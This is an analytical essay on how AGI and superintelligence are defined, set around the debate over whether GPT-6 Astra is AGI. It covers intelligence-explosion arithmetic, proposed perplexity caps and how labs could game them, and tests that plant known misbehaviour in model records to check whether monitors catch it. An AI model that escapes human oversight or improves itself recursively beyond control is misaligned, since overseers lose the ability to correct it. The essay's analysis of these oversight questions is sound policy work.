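Astra meets four of the 27 definitions. Earlier models already met three of those, so those three can't support the claim that AGI arrived with Astra. That leaves Forrester's definition, but Forrester suggests that the same label may fit Anthropic's Claude Fable in the right harness.

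The six definitions that Astra fails all require a system to cover every task, every occupation, nearly all work or every stage of research. A judge needs only one clear gap to conclude that a system falls short, but would need far more evidence to conclude that it qualifies. Strict definitions are therefore easy to apply today, but they will become harder to apply as the gaps close.

Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, don't change any of these verdicts. Both scored nearly perfectly on ARC's games, but ARC Prize still hasn't specified which resource counts in its definition. In Hong's tests, neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This is further evidence that the stricter definitions haven't been met, though the tests covered only one employer's tasks.

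### Facts, definitions and the label

Very little of the September argument was about what Astra can do. Forlini gave its score on ARC's games with the standard harness as 66 percent and ARC Prize gave it as 62.7, but no one's verdict depended on the difference. The missing results matter more. Nobody has published Astra's GDPval results, its AGI score, or a comparison with skilled adults across many kinds of work. Its results elsewhere are uneven. The AGI Society lists 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, and 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Without human scores for comparison, neither result is much evidence about whether Astra is AGI.

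Publishing all the missing tests would change some people's minds, but Walsh and Agüera y Arcas would still disagree, because Walsh requires all human abilities and Agüera y Arcas mainly requires range. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra hasn't achieved AGI on the public evidence, since no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a usable definition, she can't rule AGI in or out. She would do better to say that the question has no answer until someone picks a definition, and then give the answer under each one.

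People who agree on the facts and the definition can still disagree about what follows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said a declaration would have no significance, Information Age reports. Forrester thinks the label should change a company's plans. Siegler worries that it makes people expect the world to change overnight. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra, worries instead that if people call today's models AGI and life goes on much as before, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and be unprepared for systems that can do nearly everything people can.

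Investors seem to have sided with Altman. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that investors were indifferent to Huang's announcement. That makes sense if they already knew what Astra could do, because the label added no information about its abilities or sales.

On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. According to The Next Web, he argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His argument depends on how capable the models are and how hard they are to monitor, so whether anyone calls them AGI doesn't affect it.

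The label might still matter for one of OpenAI's commitments. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. If OpenAI officially declared that Astra was AGI, no rival could get there first, so the promise would no longer apply.

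## What counts as superintelligence

Defining superintelligence involves the same five choices as defining AGI, plus a sixth, which is how far the machine has to exceed people. I. J. Good set a very high standard in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed this slightly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which requires a superintelligence to outperform humans greatly, but only in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom excluded the chess program Fritz, which was much better than people at chess but could do nothing else.

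The top level of Google DeepMind's scale, also called artificial superintelligence, is easier to reach. A system qualifies if it outperforms every human on most cognitive tasks, even by a small margin.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", so every ambiguity in "AGI" is also in their definition. They thought such systems might do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Elon Musk used a much larger group for comparison when he predicted on X in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029.

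In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, described in the preamble as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Steve Wozniak, who proposed the coffee test, signed the statement.

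| Definition | Compared with | Share of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | the cleverest person | all intellectual activities | far |
| Bostrom, 2014 | humans | virtually all domains of interest | greatly |
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | AGI | not stated | dramatically |
| DeepMind's top level, 2023 | every person | most cognitive tasks | any |
| Musk, 2024 | all humans combined | not stated | any |
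| Public statement, 2025 | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | significantly |

None of the six definitions includes a judge or a limit on cost. The 2025 wording is also ambiguous, because a machine could outperform every human individually but not all humans working together.

The margin is also hard to define. Chess has a rating scale, on which a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 percent, but most tasks have no such scale. Some tasks also have a ceiling. No machine can far surpass a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. No machine could therefore meet Good's definition if "all" is taken literally, unless doing the same thing faster or more cheaply counts as surpassing.

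### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. One, *speed superintelligence*, can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would finish the thinking for a five-year doctorate in under four and a half hours, though any experiments would take just as long.

*Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. Existing cognitive systems include companies and scientific communities, so the group must vastly outperform these as well as any individual.

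*Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compared its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals. A chimpanzee wouldn't prove a theorem even with unlimited time, and there may be problems that people couldn't solve with unlimited time either.

Under these distinctions, the millions of fast copies of Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" might together qualify as a collective superintelligence, even if none of them was more insightful than a good Nobel Prize winner.

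### One theorem, several opponents

Suppose that each mathematician in some field has a 1 percent chance of proving a certain theorem in a given year, and a machine has a 5 percent chance. The machine is five times as likely to prove it as any one of them. But six mathematicians working independently have a slightly better chance than the machine (1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9 percent), and a field of a hundred has a 63 percent chance.

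Its owner can also run copies. A hundred copies would have a 99 percent chance of proving the theorem if their attempts were independent, but only 5 percent if they all succeeded or failed together. Anyone comparing "the machine" with humanity has to specify whether that means one copy or a data centre full of them.

A machine tested in more than one field can beat every person on average without beating the best expert in any of them. Suppose an analyst scores 100 in analysis and 10 in number theory, a number theorist scores the reverse, and a machine scores 70 in both. The machine's average is 70 and each human's is 55, but the human expert is still the better choice for a hard problem in either field. Good's definition excludes this machine because it requires the machine to surpass the analyst at analysis, while Musk's "smarter than any single human" might include it.

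An organisation can also do work that no member could do alone. About a hundred mathematicians took several decades to classify the finite simple groups, and their proof runs to more than ten thousand pages. A machine that was better than each of them at proving a single step might still have been unable to organise the whole proof.

A large group can be worse at a task than one person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet, and won. So "all humans combined" has no definite level of ability until someone specifies how they combine their efforts.

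When OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, they did better on that problem than all the mathematicians who had worked on it, even combined. This is weaker evidence that they are better than humanity at proving theorems in general, because only a small number of specialists had ever worked on the conjecture, and the models had almost certainly learned from those specialists' papers. News coverage also favors the models' successes. If models solved ten famous problems in a year and people solved thirty others that the models couldn't, the news would report the ten as victories over humanity, even though people had solved more.

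Another condition is whether the humans are allowed to use AI. If they can use the system they are competing against, they should always be able to match it, so no system could be "smarter than all humans combined". LEAP avoided a similar problem by comparing AI with professionals as of 2025.

### How far is it from AGI?

The time from AGI to superintelligence depends on how both are defined, and with some pairs of definitions superintelligence comes first. In the survey example, machines match people at the sixth of ten tasks in 2030, the ninth in 2040 and the last in 2060. If machines take another five years to become far better than people at each task, they are far better at nine tasks in 2045 and at all ten in 2065. If AGI means matching people at all ten tasks and superintelligence means being far better at nine, superintelligence arrives in 2045 and AGI in 2060.

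| | Superintelligence = far better at nine of ten (2045) | Superintelligence = far better at all ten (2065) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI = human level at six of ten (2030) | 15 years after AGI | 35 years after AGI |
| AGI = human level at all ten (2060) | 15 years **before** AGI | 5 years after AGI |

A machine can count as superintelligent before it counts as generally intelligent if the definition of AGI covers every task and the definition of superintelligence covers only virtually all of them. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the hardest delays AGI until 2060 while machines keep improving at the other nine. The first AGI would then already be far better than people at nine of the ten tasks.

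Current systems are uneven in a similar way. In late 2026, models settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But the best agent listed on the Remote Labor Index completed about a fifth of its freelance projects, and models still couldn't design an AI evaluation that METR's staff found useful. If models keep their mathematical ability while catching up at everything else, the first system to meet a strict definition of AGI will also be extraordinarily good at mathematics.

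OpenAI expected slower progress in research. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called AI systems "spikey" and said they were closer to 80 percent than 20 percent of the way to an AI researcher. It predicted very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture came less than a year after that prediction.

In the same post, OpenAI warns that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic but doesn't define them. It also admits that it has no good way to think about AI that can do tasks that would take a person centuries. This is a practical problem for METR's time horizons, because nobody can time a person on such a task. Kinniment and colleagues already find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

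### The argument for a short interval

I. J. Good thought that a superintelligent machine would quickly lead to far more intelligent ones. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". If a similar process starts with AGI, superintelligence could follow soon after, however one defines it.

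Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's base models, the raw models from the first stage of training, are already good enough that further training could turn them into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then most likely build even smarter systems.

A simple calculation shows when the definition would stop mattering. Suppose that the first doubling of ability after AGI takes a year, and that each later doubling takes *f* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

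(1 − fⁿ) ÷ (1 − f) years,

or simply *n* years if *f* is 1. One person puts superintelligence ten doublings above AGI, and another puts it twenty doublings above.

| *f* | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.9 | 6.5 years | 8.8 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 26 years | 187 years |

If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the two dates are less than a day apart, although the second standard is about a thousand times as high. If each doubling takes a fifth longer than the last, the dates are about 161 years apart. The argument therefore depends on *f* staying well below 1, which can happen only if better machines speed up research more than the remaining problems slow it down.

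The argument that superintelligence would soon follow AGI also assumes that AGI can do AI research. The chatbots of 2023 were AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, and more than three years later they hadn't led to superintelligence in Good's sense, so the interval can't be short under every definition of AGI.

A third assumption is that researchers' labor is the main limit on progress. If there aren't enough chips for experiments, a million tireless researchers may spend much of their time waiting for results. The gains also have to spread from AI research to the other tasks in the definition, including those where good and bad work are hard to tell apart.

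METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is some evidence for the argument, since AI seems to have caused much of the acceleration. But the estimate covers only one company, and a single speed-up doesn't show whether the next will be larger or smaller. People who expect a short interval may well be right about AI that can automate research, but calling a system "AGI" isn't enough to support the same conclusion.

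### Banning superintelligence

A ban on *developing* superintelligence has to apply before a superintelligent system exists. The October 2025 definition describes what a finished system can do, which a company can't test before training it. A regulator would therefore need something to measure during development, such as computing power or the results of intermediate tests.

The phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" could also leave dangerous systems out of the ban. An AI far better than people at hacking and biology might be allowed because it couldn't edit a film. The signatories could fairly reply that a short public statement only has to express an aim and that lawyers can work out the details later, though those details would decide which systems were illegal.

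Governments may not use the word "superintelligence" in the same sense. In September 2026 President Trump met AI executives, announced a voluntary safety pact and officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. If the term covers all AI, a ban on superintelligence would apply even to spam filters. The administration wasn't planning a ban, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

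OpenAI's leaders wanted a much narrower category in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying similar standards to "technology far below this bar", advice that can't be followed without knowing where the bar is.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and their second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman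 didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Their suggested measure is *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its *loss*, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what came next. If it gave probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛ to three successive words, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is e^1.39 ≈ 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

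In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for the measure because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses for some OpenAI models, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

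Perplexity can't show how smart a machine is relative to people. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models. By that comparison, AI passed human level years ago, when it could barely do arithmetic. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. A perplexity limit could still be used despite that objection, because a loss of 0.7 is a definite amount of something, whether or not it is intelligence.

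Pretraining loss leaves out much of what makes models useful. Companies measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, when the model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

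Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). By this estimate, a cap would at most halve the pace. Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. A cap would also give those companies more reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

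Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included his own company's losses. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models.

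Larsen and colleagues describe how companies could also game a limit. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, so it would get the worst possible score even if it were extremely capable. Inspectors would catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices, such as a new way of dividing text into pieces. They also worry that companies would save up better training methods during a cap and then improve very quickly once it ended. They still support a cap, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and regulators could correct it later.

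Pachocki acknowledged some of the difficulties, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can get below a certain floor. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but eight-ninths if it is 0.67. The same numerical limit could therefore be cautious or almost meaningless, depending on the floor.

### Can anyone enforce a limit without a definition?

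Regulators could enforce a perplexity limit without defining superintelligence, just as police can enforce a blood alcohol limit without defining "too drunk to drive". Both limits require a quantity to measure, a maximum value and someone to do the test. For perplexity, regulators would need a shared set of test texts and inspectors who can examine how a company trained its models.

Altman and Brockman's first principle could not be enforced as written, because judging how smart a system is relative to people requires most of the choices that the proposal leaves open. The blood alcohol limit works partly because researchers know roughly how many more accidents drivers have at each level, but there is no such curve for perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which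 loss.

Altman and Brockman also make a more promising suggestion, that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Inspectors could test this by hiding known misbehaviour in a model's records and counting how much the monitors catch. The test would still need a pass mark, but nobody would have to compare the model's intelligence with a person's. Kaplan likewise describes the aim as avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which is a more definite danger than a machine being too smart.

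Other proposals limit or track what companies do. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they want a rule that reasonable experts would apply the same way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

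All of these need somebody outside the company to check the figures. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk at Anthropic, but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster. If a limit relied on similar evidence, outside inspectors could tell the public whether a company had complied, but might not be able to show the evidence for their conclusion.

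## The argument that general intelligence is not a coherent target

The definitions so far disagree about where human level lies, but nearly all of them assume that the concept is coherent. Some critics reject that assumption, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised, that generality depends on the choice of tasks, that people will never agree on what AGI means, or that the term mainly serves the interests of the people who use it. A forecaster could accept some of these arguments and still make forecasts.

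### Are people general?

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. *Transmission versus truth*, the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of one of her talks, describes three kinds of thinking that interfere with each other. Children explore, adults pursue goals and gather resources, and older people care for others and pass on what they know. An adult who uses a new phone to call the doctor gets an appointment but learns less about the phone than a toddler who presses every button. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik describes a long, protected childhood as evolution's way of handling this conflict.

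The conflict between exploring and pursuing goals limits what one mind can do at one time. But a person can explore as a child and pursue goals as an adult, and a company can run one copy of a model to try out wild ideas and another to carry out the best of them. Definitions of AGI also require only that a system be about as good as people, who face the same conflict. It doesn't have to be both the best possible explorer and the best possible planner.

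*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and they can't see how much lies outside that range. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Programs that aren't particularly hard to write can beat him, so he is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

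Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, made this argument in December 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which covers every environment a computer could simulate. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

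That answer is correct, but it doesn't make people narrow by any standard a forecaster would use. Carlsen's weakness against computers shows how limited people are at chess, but generality is about the range of things they can do, and a chess program can't cook dinner or hold a conversation. The paper credits people with "a wide range of incredible things", so the dispute is largely about whether a wide range deserves the word "general". The LEAP forecasters could have called their target "office AI" without changing any of their dates.

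The paper also argues that, with limited resources, a system that only folds proteins should do so better than one that also folds laundry. Specialists often do have this advantage, and the best chess programs still only play chess. But the paper accepts that learning one task can help with another when the two have something in common. A general system can also hand a problem to a specialist program, and under many definitions of AGI the result would count toward the general system's abilities.

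Its replacement for AGI is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. The measure is how fast a system learns. This definition has many of the same gaps as others, since it doesn't set a speed, say which humans it means or define "useful". Because it covers *any* human task, a single difficult task could delay it for decades. Switching to it would make the target harder to reach without making the date easier to forecast.

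### One factor behind many tests

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that models good at one tended to be good at the rest. If machine intelligence consisted of separate abilities that competed with one another, models that did well on one test would instead often do badly on another. A single *general factor*, which gives each model one number, accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with typically 40 to 50 percent in people.

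Later studies found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used published scores. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75 percent of the variation across eight Danish-language tests.

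| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (89 distinct models, some at several settings) | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies use different methods, but all are far higher than unrelated tests would produce. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, one number can account for

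(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

of the variation. Twelve unrelated tests give 1/12, or about 8 percent. Zhu's twelve tests have an average correlation of 0.79, which gives 81 percent, close to the measured 79. The number of factors depends partly on the method, however. Zhu cites one study that found three factors (29 models, 27 tasks) and another that found eight (60 models, 44 tests).

A common factor isn't necessarily a common ability. Among children aged 2 to 12, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both depend on age. Release date plays a similar role for language models, since newer ones tend to be better at almost everything. Models also learn from much of the same text, and, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out, companies improve them with known tests in mind.

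Researchers can remove the effect of age by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The factor then falls from 90 to 77 percent in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In Zhu's data it falls from 74.5 to 59.6 percent of the variation the tests share, though the sample is so small that the true fall could be zero. Much of the factor remains, and shared training data could explain some or all of it. Testing that would require leading models trained on entirely different text.

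*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also looks for competing abilities. Once it removes the general factor, 7 of the 10 pairs of tests have negative correlations, and the average correlation is −0.24. This is weak evidence of trade-offs, because the calculation itself produces most of the pattern. Removing the factor leaves each model with five scores that add up to roughly zero, so the correlations between them have to average about −1/4. A few pairs are far more negative, such as school arithmetic and doctoral-level science questions at −0.80, so there may be some real specialisation.

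Whatever its cause, the factor is useful for prediction. Zhu's twelve tests include four meant to represent paid work or the use of tools over many steps, including GDPval. For each of these four, a model's average score on the other eleven tests predicted, on average, 77 percent of the variation in scores. These results don't show whether the factor would predict performance in an actual job, because all twelve tests are benchmarks.

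Scores can also rise together without reaching human level together. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on one test and 5, 7 and 9 on another. The scores correlate perfectly, but all three models do very badly on the second test. The method also can't detect an ability that every model lacks completely, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 lacked long-term memory storage. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor AGI because their tests were too similar, and they expected true AGI to be evident in both verbal and spatial tests.

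### General at what?

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which goes back to work by David Wolpert and William Macready in the 1990s, states that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose it rained on Monday and Tuesday, and a program has to predict Wednesday's weather. If every sequence of wet and dry days is equally likely, Wednesday is as likely to be dry as wet, so a program that predicts rain is right half the time, and so is one that predicts a dry day.

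*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* concludes from this theorem that a truly general AI isn't feasible. But the theorem gives every sequence equal weight, and nearly all possible sequences have no pattern. Fewer than 1 in 500 have a description even 10 bits shorter than a day-by-day list. Real weather has patterns, and so do languages, diseases and contracts, which is why people can learn about them. The theorem rules out a learner that beats its rivals on every conceivable problem, but a machine could still match people at everything people do.

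*The Relativity of AGI* makes a more careful version of the argument. It treats AGI as a relation between a system and four other things: a set of tasks, a distribution that determines how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources. One of its requirements is breadth. On a task drawn at random from the distribution, the system must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate that the definition tolerates. The paper's main results are:

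- The same system can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. To see this, give it only a task it does well, and then only a task it does badly.
- No system meets a standard under every distribution unless it meets the standard on its worst task, because one possible distribution contains nothing else.
- A small change in the distribution can be enough to make a system stop being AGI.
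- There is a limit to how much a system's average score on practice tasks can be expected to differ from its average on new tasks.
- No program can examine the code of any system whatever and always decide correctly whether it is AGI.

The first two results are sound. The second is the familiar rule that a system must pass every task, reached by a different route.

The paper overstates the third by saying that an "arbitrarily small" change is enough. That is true only for a system already at the limit of what the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5 percent of tasks. A system that fails 3 percent stops qualifying only if more than 2 percent of all the tasks are replaced with ones it fails. For a system that fails 0.1 percent, almost 5 percent would have to be replaced.

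The result about practice tasks is less discouraging than the paper suggests. The limit is √(2I/n), where *n* is the number of practice tasks and *I* is the amount of information about them that the system retains. A small *I* makes the limit small, so practice results are then a better guide to new tasks from the same distribution. The paper instead concludes that if *I* is small, good practice results can't show that a system will do well on new tasks.

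The last result concerns a method for judging every possible system by inspecting it, which forecasters don't need. They can judge a particular system by testing it on a sample of tasks, as an examiner judges a driver on a sample of roads. The definition also limits time and memory, so if the list of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run the system on all of them.

Still, the choice of distribution makes a large difference for tasks people care about. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both reasonable samples of paid work, yet GPT-5.5 did very well on the first and failed nearly all of the second. The paper is therefore right that a date for AGI has no formal meaning unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and how to evaluate them. But forecasters can supply those details, so such dates need not be the "category errors" the paper calls them.

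### A word people may always argue about

In 1956 W. B. Gallie tried to explain why people argue endlessly about words such as "art" and "democracy" even when they agree on the facts. An essentially contested concept, in his sense, meets seven conditions:

1. It expresses approval of some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most.
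4. New circumstances can change the concept in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
6. All sides trace their use back to an example whose authority they accept.
7. The competition between them helps to preserve or develop what was good in that example.

Aguilera Briones finds that AGI has several of these features. People use the term as praise, it covers many abilities, its meaning changes as new systems appear, and rival groups know they use it differently. He leaves open whether these groups share an example. This matters because Gallie used his last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones, in which people use one word for unrelated things.

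Human intelligence is the obvious candidate for a shared example of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the only existing one, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* denies that human intelligence is general. So AGI may be at least partly a confused term. That would be good news for forecasters, because using separate names can clear up a confusion.

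More evidence about what systems can do won't settle what "AGI" means. The argument over GPT-6 Astra went much as this view predicts. People mostly agreed on what the model could do but disagreed a great deal about whether that amounted to AGI.

To handle the disagreement, Aguilera Briones proposes grouping definitions by what they count as an achievement, rating each one on five criteria for whether it is fit to use in public decisions, and examining who controls it. The procedure follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *explication*, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more precise one suited to a purpose. A regulator would ask what the concept of AGI is needed for and set aside what AGI "really" is.

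Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the procedure can't be neutral, because its criteria reflect a view of what public decisions require. Someone who rejects that view can reject the ratings. But the procedure would at least show where two verdicts differ, and a government could use it to challenge or revise a company's definition.

People can make forecasts using a stated meaning of a word even if they never agree on what the word means. For centuries people have argued about what democracy is, and they can still predict whether a particular country will hold a multiparty election before 2030, although they can't prove that such an election is all that democracy means.

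### Who gains from the word

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly serve the financial interests of those trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. They argue that the promise of AGI draws money and attention away from present problems. That promise helped motivate Stargate, the data-centre project that President Trump announced with OpenAI in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed. They advise asking anyone who promises or warns of AGI which social or political problems they want to paper over.

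*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how vagueness could help to raise money. Ordinary hype is a promise of results soon and often ends in disappointment, whereas *deep hype* is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can show that it has failed. A vague product also appeals to more kinds of investor, and is easier to redefine after a setback than a specific one, such as a particular drug.

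This is a good reason to distrust announcements of AGI, especially when a contract or a share price depends on them. But a word can serve someone's interests and still refer to something. Drug companies profit from concern about high blood pressure, for example, but a nurse can still measure it. The complaint also applies most strongly to vague definitions. A company that promises "AGI soon" can always claim to be on course, but if it promises to complete half of the Remote Labor Index's projects by a given date, people can check whether it did.

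Hanna and Bender weaken their case by describing chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. Companies train the underlying models to do that, but it is a poor description of what the models can do. Systems built on them have since proved major theorems and completed about a fifth of the index's projects.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues instead that declaring AGI would have no practical consequences, whatever the definition. It suggests that if AGI were so momentous, its arrival would be obvious. But a declaration has consequences if people agree in advance that it will, as OpenAI and Microsoft once did, though the essay may well be right that the effects of AI will come gradually.

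### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, which is a clear destination from Los Angeles but not from the edge of the region. San Jose is about 340 miles from Los Angeles and San Francisco about 380, so a driver who hasn't chosen between them can set off and still estimate the journey fairly well. At Gilroy, on the region's southern edge, San Jose is about 30 miles away and San Francisco about 80, so the estimate depends much more on which city the driver chooses.

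The same thing happens with dates. In the earlier example of ten tasks, machines can do most of them in 2030 and all of them in 2060. Depending on the definition, the wait was 70 or 100 years in 1960 and is 4 or 34 years in 2026. The gap is 30 years in both cases, but it was less than half of the shorter wait in 1960 and is more than seven times the shorter wait in 2026.

In *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which was useful while everyone was far away from it. She adds that if AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, the differences between definitions might never have mattered, because systems would have met them all at roughly the same time. Progress has been uneven, so systems meet different definitions at different times. She thinks "superintelligence"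 is still far enough away to serve as a direction, as AGI was twenty years ago. The proposals to limit superintelligence suggest that the term is becoming less useful in this way too, because a legal limit needs an exact threshold.

The comparison also assumes that all the destinations lie in roughly the same direction. The general factor is some evidence that they do for text-based tests, since models that improve on one usually improve on the others. It is not evidence about physical tasks such as wiring houses or turning patients over in bed. Some early researchers expected chess to lead toward human-level AI, but as chess programs improved, they did not get better at most other tasks.

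### Which definitions survive

None of the four objections defeats every definition. Human specialisation and the no-free-lunch theorem rule out an AI that outperforms every alternative at every conceivable problem, but few forecasters mean that by AGI. Task dependence is a more serious objection because it defeats most one-sentence definitions, including OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" and the bare phrase "human-level". A longer definition avoids this objection only if it specifies the tasks, weights and limits.

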